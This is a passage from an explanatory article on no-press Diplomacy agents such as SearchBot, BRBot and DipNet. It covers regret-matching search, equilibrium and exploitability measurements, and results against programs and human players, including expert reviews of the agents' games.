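By playing the equilibrium policy, France loses 0.007 if Germany plays as BRBot predicts but gains 0.036 if Germany always contests. The policy also gives Germany less reason to contest so often, because Germany averages 0.141 against it whatever it does.

France is still not fully protected, because Germany could contest every time at no loss to itself, which would cut France's score from 0.17 to 0.156. This is possible because the two players' scores don't add up to a constant. In a zero-sum game, Germany couldn't push France below its equilibrium score. France could guarantee itself 0.17 by always supporting the move, but Germany would then do best to hold, and France would be tempted to drop the support.

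### What regret matching guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average policies approach an equilibrium as the number of rounds grows. This also happens in some other games, including the Burgundy example. Multiplying France's scores by 0.7 and then shifting each player's scores by amounts that depend only on the other player's choice would make the example zero-sum. Neither change affects the probabilities that regret matching produces.

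With seven players, the guarantee is weaker. The record of the players' joint actions approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, as does Anthony and colleagues' idealized fictitious play, and the players' choices in it may depend on one another. For example, two allies might attack Munich together in half the rounds and Vienna together in the other half. If each drew its action separately, they would attack different cities half the time. SearchBot controls only one power, so it can't make the others choose the matching action.

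Even an exact equilibrium might not help with seven players. Brown and Sandholm (2019) give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player chooses a place on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If each player independently picks an equilibrium and takes a place in it, the players will probably not end up evenly spaced.

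Gray and colleagues used regret matching anyway, largely because a related method with no stronger guarantee had worked for Pluribus in poker. Computing an exact equilibrium was also impractical. Brown and Sandholm note that, with more than two players, even the best complete method can handle only a handful of strategies per player. They argue that a program for such games should aim to beat strong opponents consistently, whether or not its strategy fits a particular theoretical definition.

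This argument depends on poker being similar enough to Diplomacy, but poker players aren't allowed to form alliances. Gray and colleagues write that nobody had previously shown the method to work in such a complex game involving cooperation. They therefore had to measure how well it worked in Diplomacy.

### Does the search get close to an equilibrium?

The theory limits how quickly regret can grow. For ordinary regret matching, the limit that Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, use is:

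average regret per round ≤ D × √(number of actions / number of rounds)

D is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. With scores from 0 to 1, 15 actions and 2,048 rounds, the limit is about 0.086. If France were still that far below the score of its best action, it could be losing a large part of its expected score, so the formula alone can't show that 2,048 rounds are enough.

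Gray and colleagues measured the distance from equilibrium in simulated games between SearchBot and six DipNets. On each turn, they calculated how much each player could gain by switching to its best candidate while the others kept their policies, then added up the gains, which total zero at an equilibrium.

In the Burgundy example, if both players toss a coin, France can't gain by switching, but Germany can gain 0.0075 by always contesting. Averaged over the two rounds above, France moves without support 75% of the time and Germany contests 75% of the time. France could then gain about 0.019 by switching and Germany about 0.008, a total of 0.027. The two rounds have moved the players further from equilibrium, and they need many more to settle.

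In the simulated games, the total fell as the number of rounds increased. Blueprint's own probabilities were only slightly better by this measure than choosing at random from the shortlist. A policy can therefore predict people well and still leave every player with much to gain by changing actions.

The researchers also checked for the Lemonade Stand problem. They ran the search twice independently and averaged the two policies. If the runs had found incompatible equilibria, the average should have been much further from equilibrium than either policy, but it was about as close. This suggests that several copies of SearchBot would play compatible policies. It is weaker evidence about games with people, because both runs used the same shortlists and estimates from Blueprint, which people don't use.

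### Giving recent rounds more weight

Two changes make SearchBot's regret matching converge faster. The first, *linear weighting*, multiplies the regrets from round t by t, so the tenth round counts ten times as much as the first. Early rounds get less weight because the players are still choosing almost at random.

In their 2018 paper, Brown and Sandholm show how much one early round can slow learning. A player chooses among three actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. In the first round, all three are equally likely, so the policy averages about −333,333. The actions worth 0 and 1 therefore get almost equal regrets, 333,333 and 333,334. From then on, the player learns only from the difference of 1 between them and takes 471,407 rounds to settle on the best action, compared with 970 under linear weighting.

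SearchBot's shortlists can also contain bad actions, such as ordering every unit to hold. After 256 rounds, the first round makes up 0.4% of an unweighted total but only 0.003% of a linearly weighted total.

The second change, *optimism*, counts the latest round twice when setting the next policy. The extra weight lasts only until the next round is played. It helps if the other players are likely to act similarly in that round.

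In the Burgundy example, ordinary regret matching has France support its move 50% of the time in round 3. Linear weighting raises this to 75%, and adding optimism raises it to 87.5%. Both changes make France respond more strongly to Germany having just started contesting Burgundy.

*Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues, 2015) proved that some learning methods with this kind of emphasis on recent rounds converge faster in games with many players. If every player uses one, average regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−3/4) over T rounds, compared with a worst case of T^(−1/2) for standard methods. With 16 times as many rounds, average regret would fall to an eighth of its earlier value instead of a quarter. The proof doesn't cover the sampled regret matching that SearchBot uses, so optimism is worth trying there but isn't guaranteed to help.

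### Why SearchBot plays the final policy

The guarantees apply to the average policy over all rounds, but SearchBot, like Pluribus, draws its action from the last round's policy. The average still gives some probability to bad actions from early rounds, which the final policy has usually dropped.

The risk is that the final policy often puts nearly all its probability on one action. In the Burgundy example, Germany's policy for round 3 is to contest every time, so a French player who knew this would always support the move. There is also a theoretical reason for caution. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) proves that when players learn from randomly drawn actions, the current policies of some methods that favour recent rounds never settle, even though their average policies do.

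Gray and colleagues argue that opponents can't exploit this, because the final policy depends on random draws during the search, which opponents don't know even if they have SearchBot's code. In effect, they face an average of all the final policies the search might have produced.

To test this, the researchers ran regret matching 1,024 times on each of two Diplomacy positions, with 256 rounds per run and different random draws each time. They also tested two-player games with random scores between 0 and 1 and either 10 or 100 actions per player. The table shows the exploitability of the resulting policies, where lower is better.

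| Policy | First turn | Second turn | Random game, 10 actions | Random game, 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One final policy | 0.00880 | 0.0580 | 0.478 | 0.706 |
| One average policy | 0.00065 | 0.0140 | 0.078 | 0.225 |
| Many final policies, averaged | 0.00038 | 0.0077 | 0.019 | 0.063 |
| Many average policies, averaged | 0.00027 | 0.0074 | 0.035 | 0.092 |

On the first turn, an opponent who knew SearchBot's final policy could exploit it about 14 times as much as they could exploit a single average policy. The third row applies to an opponent who doesn't know the random draws, and there exploitability is only a little over half that of a single average policy.

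That comparison somewhat favors the final policy. If SearchBot drew its action from the average policy instead, opponents wouldn't know the random draws behind that policy either, so the fourth row would apply. The fourth row is slightly better than the third on the two Diplomacy turns, but worse in the random games. The results therefore support the more modest conclusion that using the final policy does little harm in Diplomacy as long as opponents can't predict it. The two Diplomacy positions are also from the first year, when each power has only a few units.

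### One search of the opening position

Gray and colleagues published a table of some of the actions considered in one search of the opening turn, which used 512 rounds and eight candidates for each power. In every French action listed, the fleet in Brest goes to the Mid-Atlantic Ocean. Germany's fleet goes to Denmark and its army in Berlin to Kiel. Turkey's fleet goes to the Black Sea and its army in Constantinople to Bulgaria.

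| Power and remaining orders | Blueprint | After the search | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: Marseille to Burgundy, Paris to Gascony | 9.1% | 92.0% | 21.8% |
| France: Paris to Burgundy, supported by Marseille | 42.6% | 7.0% | 18.9% |
| France: Paris to Burgundy, Marseille to Spain | 17.0% | 0.02% | 17.7% |
| Germany: Munich to Tyrolia | 1.4% | 39.1% | 21.4% |
| Germany: Munich supports Paris to Burgundy | 2.1% | 39.0% | 21.4% |
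| Germany: Munich holds | 1.6% | 16.6% | 21.7% |
| Germany: Munich to Burgundy | 21.9% | 4.2% | 21.4% |
| Germany: Munich to the Ruhr | 47.4% | 1.2% | 21.3% |
| Turkey: Smyrna to Armenia | 25.3% | 82.6% | 13.8% |
| Turkey: Smyrna to Constantinople | 61.7% | 3.1% | 12.8% |

The search gives almost no probability to any power holding all its units. It also favours a French opening that the Burgundy example left out, in which France moves its Marseille army to Burgundy without support and uses its Paris army elsewhere. The unsupported move makes sense in the search because Germany contests Burgundy only 4% of the time, compared with about 27% under Blueprint.

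SearchBot's predictions of its opponents' moves can differ greatly from how people play. People playing Germany often move from Munich to the Ruhr, but the search gives that move almost no probability. Regret matching starts with equal probabilities for all candidate actions, so Blueprint's probabilities affect which actions are shortlisted but not the probabilities the search then assigns them. BRBot would predict the German player's usual moves better, but SearchBot is better prepared if the player departs from them.

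The exact German percentages are not very reliable. The five estimated scores are within half a percentage point of each other, yet the probabilities range from 1% to 39%. Holding has the highest score but only the third-highest probability. These are final-round policies from a single run, and another run could easily rank the actions differently.

Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion, reviewed some of SearchBot's games for Gray and colleagues. In one, SearchBot played Germany and opened with an unusual move to Tyrolia, which Goff called "stronger than most players realise".

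### Settings and cost

SearchBot used between 256 and 4,096 rounds per turn. It ran on one graphics processor and eight ordinary processor cores. These were its usual settings:

| | Online games with 24-hour turns | Live games, and games against other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per unit (M) | 5 | 3.5 |
| Rounds of regret matching | 2,048 | 256 |
| Movement phases played out by Blueprint | 3 | 2 |
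| Time per turn | About 20 minutes | About 2 minutes |

With 110 evaluations per round, 2,048 rounds on the opening turn require about 225,000 evaluations, each with its own short continuation. Even at its fastest settings, SearchBot typically needs at least a minute per turn. Albert took 5 to 10 seconds, and Pluribus between 1 and 33 seconds for each search. SearchBot is fast enough for an online game with a day for each turn, but playing the huge number of games that reinforcement learning requires would take a great deal of computation.

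Gray and colleagues varied SearchBot's settings in games against six DipNets. SearchBot scored far above Blueprint's 20.2% even when it considered only two actions, so much of the benefit apparently comes from choosing well between the most obvious options. But considering more actions can matter on a particular turn. The French opening that the search preferred was fourth on Blueprint's list, so a search with two candidates would have missed it.

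Playing out more than three or four movement phases did not improve results further, probably because the extra phases mostly add more of Blueprint's predictions. More rounds of regret matching bring the policies closer to equilibrium, but with diminishing returns. By the worst-case formula, halving the average regret takes four times as many rounds.

Searching over two turns instead of one would be much harder than playing out an extra turn with Blueprint. Each combination of actions on the first turn leads to a position with its own set of choices, so the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the depth of the search. Gray and colleagues left deeper search for future work.

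### Trouble in the endgame

According to Gray and colleagues, SearchBot plays particularly well in the early and middle game but sometimes struggles near the end. It may keep attacking the players whose help it needs to stop a power that is about to win.

The researchers confirmed that one cause in some positions was SearchBot's shortlist, which contained no action that could prevent the loss. Regret matching chooses only from the shortlist, so running it for more rounds would not help.

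The shortlist grows in proportion to the number of units, but the number of possible actions grows exponentially. A power with 12 units has about 95 million billion possible actions, and SearchBot considers 60 of them. Blueprint also has fewer training examples of any given endgame position, because the pieces can be arranged in many more ways late in the game. It may therefore be worse at suggesting the right action late in the game, when the shortlist covers the smallest share of the possibilities.

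A good defence may also depend on an exact combination of orders. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which France is in a strong position unless Austria plays one of two combinations of orders that would drive the French army out of Tyrolia. Choosing Austria's orders at random would produce one of the two about once in a million tries.

Gray and colleagues suggest another possible cause. Blueprint's network sees only the current board and the most recent orders, so it may not predict how a player will behave after SearchBot attacks them. If the simulated continuation has that player helping to hold back the leader despite the attack, SearchBot will underestimate how much the attack hurts its own position.

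Goff saw the problem in a game that SearchBot played as France. It defended well for years, but around 1906 it needed to stop attacking Germany and help Italy keep another power from reaching 18 centres. It never did, and the other power won. Goff thought SearchBot was partly to blame and called its play "flat out strategically wrong". Goff suspected a fault in what the program was rewarded for, while Gray and colleagues' explanations concern the shortlist and Blueprint's predictions. It isn't possible to tell from this game alone which was responsible.

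In another game, SearchBot missed a win as Austria. England failed to defend St Petersburg properly four turns in a row. Goff worked out that Austria could have taken the city and won the game by moving in from Moscow with support from Livonia, while two other armies supported Livonia. Gray and colleagues don't explain the mistake, but a short list could easily leave out a plan that needs four coordinated orders.

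Bakhtin and colleagues' 2021 paper describes a way to find such actions, based on a method called *double oracle*. The program first computes an equilibrium from the usual shortlist. It then takes one of a player's likely actions, picks a random location, and gives new random orders to the player's units next to that location. It tests many such variations against the other players' equilibrium policies. If the best one would raise the player's score by enough, the program adds it to the shortlist and computes the equilibrium again.

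Changing the orders of a few neighbouring units worked better than choosing whole actions at random, because it keeps most of a good action intact and changes the units most likely to need each other's support. The method can therefore find a defence that Blueprint would never have suggested, as long as it is a small change from an action already on the list.

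## How the 2020 agents compare, with each other and with people

Gray and colleagues played SearchBot against other programs and against people online, and looked for opponents that could learn to beat it. SearchBot was much stronger than DipNet or Blueprint. It is less clear how far SearchBot was ahead of BRBot, and how badly a determined opponent could exploit it.

### Games between the five agents

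Each cell of this table gives the average sum-of-squares score of the row's agent when it plays alone against six copies of the column's agent. A score of 14.3% would mean the lone agent did as well as its opponents.

| One copy of… | vs six SearchBots | vs six BRBots | vs six Blueprints | vs six DipNet RLs | vs six DipNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 17.2% ± 1.3 | 52.7% ± 1.3 | 35.2% ± 1.8 | 51.1% ± 1.9 |
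| BRBot | 11.1% ± 1.1 | – | 69.3% ± 1.7 | 43.7% ± 1.0 | 67.3% ± 1.0 |
| Blueprint | 0.9% ± 0.2 | 0.3% ± 0.1 | – | 7.5% ± 1.0 | 20.2% ± 1.3 |
| DipNet RL | 0.6% ± 0.2 | 0.1% ± 0.1 | 10.5% ± 1.1 | – | 18.9% ± 1.4 |
| DipNet | 0.7% ± 0.2 | 0.1% ± 0.1 | 11.6% ± 0.1 | 6.7% ± 0.9 | – |

Each row shows how one agent does against different opponents, and each column shows how hard it is to score against six copies of the same agent. For example, one BRBot averaged 67.3% against six DipNets, which left the DipNets about 5.5% each. In the reverse match, shown in the bottom row, one DipNet averaged 0.1% against six BRBots.

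The ± figures are presumably standard errors, as they are in the paper's results against people. A gap of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance. The ±0.1 for DipNet against six Blueprints is about a tenth of the errors next to it and may be a misprint.

Searching one turn ahead improved results far more than better imitation did. The changes that turned DipNet into Blueprint raised the score against six DipNets from 14.3% to 20.2%. Adding search to Blueprint raised it to 51.1% or 67.3%, depending on the kind of search. The three agents that play without search all scored below 1% against six copies of an agent that searches.

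### Why BRBot beats Blueprint by more but loses to SearchBot

BRBot scores higher than SearchBot against all three agents that don't search. Against six Blueprints, the gap is 16.6 percentage points, nearly eight times its standard error.

BRBot has an advantage against Blueprint because it is designed for opponents that play as Blueprint does. SearchBot is designed for opponents that search as it does, so it guards against strong replies that Blueprint never makes. In the Burgundy example, the equilibrium policy lowered France's expected score by 0.007 when Germany behaved as Blueprint predicted. Such small losses can add up over a game.

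BRBot also does almost as well against DipNet as against Blueprint, although it has no model of DipNet. DipNet and Blueprint both learned to imitate people from overlapping game records, so predicting Blueprint's moves is apparently good enough for playing against DipNet.

SearchBot scores 52.7% against Blueprint and 51.1% against DipNet, a difference of less than one standard error. The table therefore gives little support to Gray and colleagues' explanation that SearchBot scores highest against Blueprint because it can predict that agent most accurately.

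When BRBot and SearchBot play each other, BRBot's prediction is wrong about all six opponents. One SearchBot averages 17.2% against six BRBots, which average 13.8% each. One BRBot averages 11.1% against six SearchBots, which average 14.8% each. SearchBot scores higher in both matches, but only by three or four percentage points. Its 17.2% is 2.2 standard errors above an equal share, and BRBot's 11.1% is 2.9 standard errors below. Luck is unlikely to explain both results together, but the evidence is much weaker than for any comparison between a searching agent and one that doesn't search.

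The margin is probably small because the two agents use the same shortlists and estimate scores the same way, differing only in their predictions of what the other players will do. SearchBot also doesn't try to find out whom it is playing. Suppose it plays Germany in the Burgundy example, and a French BRBot makes its unsupported move every time. A German player who noticed this would always contest Burgundy and score 0.17. SearchBot still contests it only half the time and averages 0.145, slightly more than the 0.141 it would get against an equilibrium player.

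Anthony and colleagues describe 1v6 games in evolutionary terms. In those terms, a SearchBot could invade a group of BRBots, but a BRBot would do badly in a group of SearchBots. In a group of imitators, BRBot would be a better newcomer than SearchBot. People are more like imitators than like SearchBots, so games between BRBot and people would have been interesting, but Gray and colleagues entered only SearchBot in games against people.

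### Is DipNet RL better than DipNet?

DipNet has a higher TrueSkill rating than its self-play version, DipNet RL, but DipNet RL is ahead in all three sets of 1v6 matches between the two.

| Test | DipNet | DipNet RL |
|---|---|---|
| TrueSkill rating, mixed games (Paquette and colleagues) | 28.1 | 27.4 |
| Games won, alone against six of the other (Paquette and colleagues) | 6.2% | 14.0% |
| Score, alone against six of the other (Anthony and colleagues) | 8.3% | 15.1% |
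| Score, alone against six of the other (Gray and colleagues) | 6.7% | 18.9% |
| Score, alone against six Blueprints (Gray and colleagues) | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| Score, alone against six FPPI-2s (Anthony and colleagues) | 0.8% | 0.9% |

The last two rows matter because neither agent trained against the opponents in them. Playing alone against those opponents, DipNet RL does no better than DipNet. This agrees with the TrueSkill ratings, which also came from games between different agents, and suggests that self-play didn't make DipNet RL a better player in general.

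The results are different against six copies of DipNet RL. The next table shows how well other agents do alone against six copies of each program. The first three rows come from Gray and colleagues and the rest from Anthony and colleagues. The two groups scored draws differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| One copy of… | vs six DipNets | vs six DipNet RLs |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 20.2% | 7.5% |
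| BRBot | 67.3% | 43.7% |
| SearchBot | 51.1% | 35.2% |
| DeepMind's imitation network | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| FPPI-1 | 26.4% | 28.0% |
| IBR | 20.7% | 30.5% |
| FPPI-2 | 19.4% | 32.5% |

Agents that imitate people, or search on top of an imitator, do much worse against six DipNet RLs than against six DipNets, while DeepMind's self-play agents do better. A group of DipNet RLs may play in ways that block a seventh player who plays like a person but leave openings for one with another style. Neither team investigated this.

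DeepMind's own agents show a hint of the same effect. When one FPPI-2 played six FPPI-2s from a different training run, it averaged 12.7%, and the equivalent figure for IBR was 12.9%. Since the agents had learned by the same method, the expected result was an equal share, about 14.3%. Copies from a single run seem to work slightly better with each other than with an agent from another run.

A reviewer of the DipNet paper by Paquette and colleagues accepted 1v6 games as a test because DipNet was so far ahead of the older programs, but warned that closer contests might need a different evaluation. DipNet against DipNet RL and SearchBot against BRBot are two such contests. A tournament mixing all five agents would have helped, but Gray and colleagues report only 1v6 scores.

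### SearchBot against Albert

All five agents learned from human games, directly or through Blueprint, and might share weaknesses that none of them can exploit. Albert is a useful check because van Hal wrote its rules by hand. Gray and colleagues ran 25 games with one SearchBot against six Alberts, and SearchBot's average score was 69.3%.

No standard error is reported for this figure, but scores lie between 0% and 100%, so with this average over 25 games it is at most about nine points. Even with an error that large, SearchBot is far above 14.3%. DipNet had won 28.9% of its games against six Alberts. That figure counts only outright wins, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but SearchBot's improvement over DipNet is probably large.

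### 116 anonymous games against people

SearchBot played 116 no-press games on webDiplomacy under several accounts. The players were anonymous, so its opponents didn't know they were facing a program. Most games allowed 24 hours per turn, but some were live games with five-minute turns.

SearchBot averaged 26.6% ± 3.2, compared with 14.3% for an average player. The difference is almost four standard errors, so SearchBot was almost certainly better than the average player it met. It won 16 games, shared in 43 draws and got nothing from the other 57.

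Most of SearchBot's advantage came from winning outright. It won 13.8% of its games, while an average player in Paquette and colleagues' collection of games won between 5% and 6%. It shared in a draw in 37% of its games, about as often as the average player (39%). The collection includes full-press games, so the comparison is rough. SearchBot's draws were worth about a third of the points each, as a three-way draw would be.

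The average also depends on how the games were scored. SearchBot estimated sum-of-squares scores, but most of the games split draws equally, so it was usually optimizing for a slightly different score from the one that counted. Rescoring every game by sum-of-squares raises its average to 30.9% ± 3.5. Without rescoring, giving each of the seven powers equal weight hardly changes the average (26.9% ± 3.3).

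Gray and colleagues also kept changing SearchBot during the three-month trial, in which a single game often lasted one or two months. They fixed serious bugs, improved the algorithm and updated the network, so the 26.6% is an average over several versions. The last version may have been better, but the paper doesn't give separate results for it.

People also had to enter SearchBot's draw votes by hand, because the site's interface for programs did not support them. They followed a fixed rule, voting for a draw if SearchBot had gained no centre in two years or if it expected a lower score from playing on than from an immediate draw. The rule left little to human judgement, but it was an addition to the search, and it affected how 43 of the games ended.

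### Results for each power

| Power | SearchBot's score | People's average | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 31.4% ± 9.4 | 11.0% | 17 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| England | 38.0% ± 10.1 | 12.6% | 16 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| France | 19.0% ± 6.2 | 16.9% | 19 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Germany | 36.8% ± 8.0 | 15.0% | 16 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Italy | 31.5% ± 10.5 | 11.6% | 14 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Russia | 17.6% ± 7.6 | 14.8% | 18 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
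| Turkey | 14.6% ± 7.0 | 18.2% | 16 | 1 | 4 | 11 |

Gray and colleagues point out that SearchBot did particularly well with Austria, Germany and Italy, the powers in the middle of the map. People find these powers hard to play because they have to keep track of how all the players affect each other. A program that searches over all seven players' actions would plausibly have an advantage there.

The evidence for this is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. SearchBot scored best with England, which is on the edge of the map. It played only 14 to 19 games with each power, so one more win would raise its score with that power by five to seven points. SearchBot was clearly above the human average with Germany and England, and probably with Austria and Italy. With France, Russia and Turkey, its results were statistically indistinguishable from an average player's. People score highest with Turkey,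 but SearchBot won only one of its 16 games with that power.

### Ranked 17th of 901

An average score doesn't account for how good the opponents were, so Gray and colleagues used Ghost-Rating, which webDiplomacy players use to rank one another. *Ghost-Rating FAQ* explains that a member known as TheGhostmaker developed it in 2008 from the Elo system used in chess. Beating a strong player earns more credit than beating a weak one, and games that end before autumn 1903 don't count.

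Diplomacy World's *How exactly does it work?* gives the basic formula:

new rating = old rating + V × (result − expected result)

Everyone starts at 100. The results of the seven players in a game add up to 1, with a sole winner getting all of it or the players in a draw sharing it equally. V controls how quickly ratings change. Ratings work as ratios, so a player rated 120 should win twice as often as a player rated 60 in the same game. This means that:

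expected result = player's own rating / sum of all seven ratings

SearchBot's final rating, with the games from its accounts combined, was 183.4. Against six players rated 100, the formula predicts a result of 183.4/783.4, or 23.4%, a little below SearchBot's actual average of 26.6%. Its opponents may have been slightly weaker than average, or its rating may still have been climbing from 100 when the trial ended.

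webDiplomacy keeps a separate category for "gunboat", the players' name for no-press. Among the site's 901 no-press players, SearchBot ranked 17th, in the top 2%. That is a strong result, though the ranking probably flatters it somewhat. A player who has finished only a few games will still have a rating near 100, and a list of 901 people on an open website is likely to include many such players. SearchBot was well above the typical player and somewhere among the good ones, with 16 people still ahead of it.

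### A world champion's view of seven games

Andrew Goff commented on seven of SearchBot's games for Gray and colleagues and gave each a mark out of ten.

| SearchBot's power | Mark | Goff's main point |
|---|---|---|
| England | 10 | Precise builds and timing, and no obvious mistakes |
| Germany | 9 | Aggressive early, then efficient |
| Russia | 7 | Good tactics, but a poor balance of armies and fleets |
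| Austria | 5 | Very good until it missed a winning move |
| Austria | 5 | Other players attacked it early, and it fought on well |
| Italy | 3 | Impatient, with an early attack on Austria that was a mistake |
| France | 2 | Good defence, then failed to help stop a winner |

The marks average just under six. The researchers picked the games for being interesting, so the marks are a poor guide to how well SearchBot usually played, but they show how uneven its play could be. Goff called the England game the best no-press game he had seen in ages. He thought the Italy game looked like a human's, because most people are "rubbish at Italy" too.

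Goff mostly praised SearchBot's tactics and criticized its strategy. As Austria it kept going after Russian centres without working out where an eighteenth centre would come from. It also made some tactical mistakes, such as using two units in that same game to support a move that needed only one, the sort of detail Goff expected a program to get right.

Several of his comments fit the way SearchBot searches. As Germany, it made a move into Belgium that he thought would work nine times in ten and fail disastrously the tenth, a risk that people don't often take. He also wondered why it didn't give France more chances to make a mistake, and suspected that it had trained against other programs. SearchBot had no such training, but its search assumes that every player chooses orders as carefully as it does, so it wouldn't favor moves that depend on an opponent's mistake.

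SearchBot still took advantage of blunders. In the Austria game with the missed win, Goff noticed that it was making the moves most likely to lead opponents into errors. SearchBot won two games, as Germany and as England, and Turkey played badly in both. Goff says that sole victories usually depend on somebody playing terribly, but that the winner still has to be precise.

In the Russia game, Russia and Turkey appeared to signal an alliance through their moves in autumn 1903, which Goff found impressive. Later SearchBot, playing Russia, built a fleet in Sevastopol, on the Black Sea. An army there would have been more useful and would not have alarmed Turkey. SearchBot has no separate mechanism for signalling, so anything it communicated was a by-product of choosing orders that seemed likely to score well.

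### Measuring exploitability

SearchBot's webDiplomacy results come from games against people who had no chance to study it. Gray and colleagues point out that players might adapt to a strong agent. Some would copy its style, and others would then look for ways to beat that style. An agent with a serious weakness could therefore do well at first but badly once players had adapted.

Exploitability measures this risk. It is the average amount that a player could gain by switching to a best response while everyone else keeps to the same policies:

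e(π) = [sum over all players i of (max over π*ᵢ of vᵢ(π*ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − vᵢ(π))] / N

π stands for the policies of all N players, and π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except player i. vᵢ(π) is player i's average score if nobody switches policy. The term with the maximum is player i's score with the best possible policy against the same opponents. The difference between the two is player i's gain from switching, and the formula averages this gain over the seven powers. Bakhtin and colleagues instead define exploitability as the largest gain available to any one player.

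If all seven players are copies of one agent, their scores average 1/7, or about 14.3%. The agent's exploitability is a best responder's average score minus that 14.3%. For example, if best responders average 50%, the agent's exploitability is 35.7 percentage points. Exploitability can't be negative, because a best responder can always average 1/7 by playing exactly as the agent does.

Nobody can calculate an exact best response for a whole game of Diplomacy, so researchers look for a good one and measure its score. That score is a lower limit on what the best response would score. If the one they find averages 50%, the best response would average at least 50%.

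### Programs trained to beat one agent

Gray and colleagues trained exploiters by reinforcement learning, starting each one as a copy of the agent it was meant to beat. Fixing the other six players' policies makes them an unchanging, though unpredictable, environment, so the exploiter faces an ordinary learning problem.

Training became unstable when an exploiter's play grew too predictable. The usual remedy is to reward the policy for its entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are:

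H(π) = −[sum over all actions a of π(a) × log π(a)]

There are far too many actions to add up. Measuring the entropy of each unit's order separately didn't work well either, probably because the orders depend so much on one another. The researchers therefore estimated the effect from sampled actions, using:

change in H = −average over sampled actions of [(1 + log π(a)) × change in log π(a)]

The entropy reward lowers a sampled action's probability if it is above about 37%, where the bracket (1 + log π(a)) is positive, and raises it if it is below. Gray and colleagues found this step critical for stable training.

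The exploiter trained against Blueprint averaged at least 54%, so Blueprint's exploitability is at least 39.7 points. Against six Blueprints, SearchBot averages 52.7% and BRBot averages 69.3%, so BRBot exploits Blueprint better than the program trained to do so. However, the trained exploiter faced Blueprint at a temperature of 0.5, while BRBot faced it at 0.1, where it may be easier to exploit. Even with this difference, BRBot's result suggests that the lower limit of 39.7 points could be far below the true value.

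SearchBot was too slow for this kind of training, so the researchers had it play against itself and trained a network to imitate its orders. This network, SearchBot-clone, plays worse than SearchBot but chooses its orders almost instantly. An exploiter averaged at least 42% against six SearchBot-clones, so the clone's exploitability is at least 27.7 points.

Gray and colleagues say that SearchBot is "almost certainly" far less exploitable than its clone. They didn't measure this, but results from Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind offer some support. Anthony's team also trained networks to imitate a search's choices, and measured how exploitable both the networks and the search were. Their exploiter, a version of Sampled Best Response, predicted its opponents' orders from a few samples of their own policy. The table shows how far it scored above an equal share when it used four samples.

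| Agent | Network alone | Network with search |
|---|---|---|
| IBR | 34.1 points | 18.7 points |
| FPPI-1 | 36.4 points | 37.3 points |
| FPPI-2 | 41.1 points | 27.1 points |

With IBR and FPPI-2, the search was much harder to exploit than the network trained to imitate it, but with FPPI-1 there was no real difference. If SearchBot resembles IBR and FPPI-2, it would be much harder to exploit than its clone. However, some of SearchBot's weaknesses, such as attacking the players it needs in the endgame, come from the search and its shortlists, and an exploiter might learn to use those too.

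Anthony and colleagues describe all their agents as fairly exploitable and give 48% as an example of the strongest exploiters' score. The 41.1 points for FPPI-2 would mean a score of about 55%. FPPI-2 was their best agent in 1v6 games, yet its network was the easiest of the three to exploit in this test. The margins were still rising as the exploiter used more samples, so the true figures are probably higher.

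The DeepMind figures can't be compared directly with Gray and colleagues' 54% and 42%, because the scoring rules and exploiters differed. A reviewer of the DeepMind paper by Anthony and colleagues recommended training an exploiter by reinforcement learning against six fixed agents, because this would probably find better responses and make agents easier to compare. Gray and colleagues used that method, but only on their own agents.

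### Two experts against six SearchBots

People can exploit a program in ways that a trained exploiter might miss. Gray and colleagues invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention. In each game, one of them played against six copies of DipNet, Blueprint or SearchBot. Together they played 35 games against each program, five as each power. The scores are the human players' averages.

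| Expert's opponents | All games | Austria | England | France | Germany | Italy | Russia | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six DipNets | 39.1% | 40% | 28.4% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45.1% |
| Six Blueprints | 22.5% | 20% | 20% | 4.3% | 33% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Six SearchBots | 5.7% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The experts exploited DipNet easily and Blueprint to some extent. Against SearchBot, they scored nothing in 30 of 35 games. They earned their entire average score of 5.7% in the five games they played as France, which together gave them as many points as two outright wins.

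The conditions did not favour SearchBot. The experts played each power against DipNet first, then Blueprint and then SearchBot, so they had the most practice when they faced SearchBot. SearchBot also ran on its faster settings for live games.

The paper's abstract concludes that SearchBot is "unexploitable by expert humans", but 35 games are too few to show that. If the experts' points came from two wins, a player with an even one-in-seven (14.3%) chance of winning each game would do that badly or worse about 11% of the time. The experts' true average against SearchBot could therefore be a little above 14.3%. It is very unlikely to be as high as the 22.5% they scored against Blueprint, because a player with that chance of winning would win two games or fewer less than 1% of the time. The results are good evidence for the milder statement elsewhere in the paper, that SearchBot is less exploitable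 than the earlier agents.

The French games are also inconclusive. A score of 40% is well above an equal share, and the experts may have found a real weakness that SearchBot shows only against a human France. But if two wins were distributed at random among the 35 games, both would come from the same power about one time in eight. Another 20 or 30 games as France would have tested this better than five with each power.

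Moore and Fried's failure to exploit SearchBot also doesn't show that nobody can. They averaged 5.7%, while a seventh SearchBot in the same seat would have averaged 14.3%. They were far from a best response, so their score is almost no evidence of how well a best responder would do. They had won their places by playing full-press Diplomacy, where a player can talk a neighbour out of an attack, but they couldn't talk to anyone in these games.

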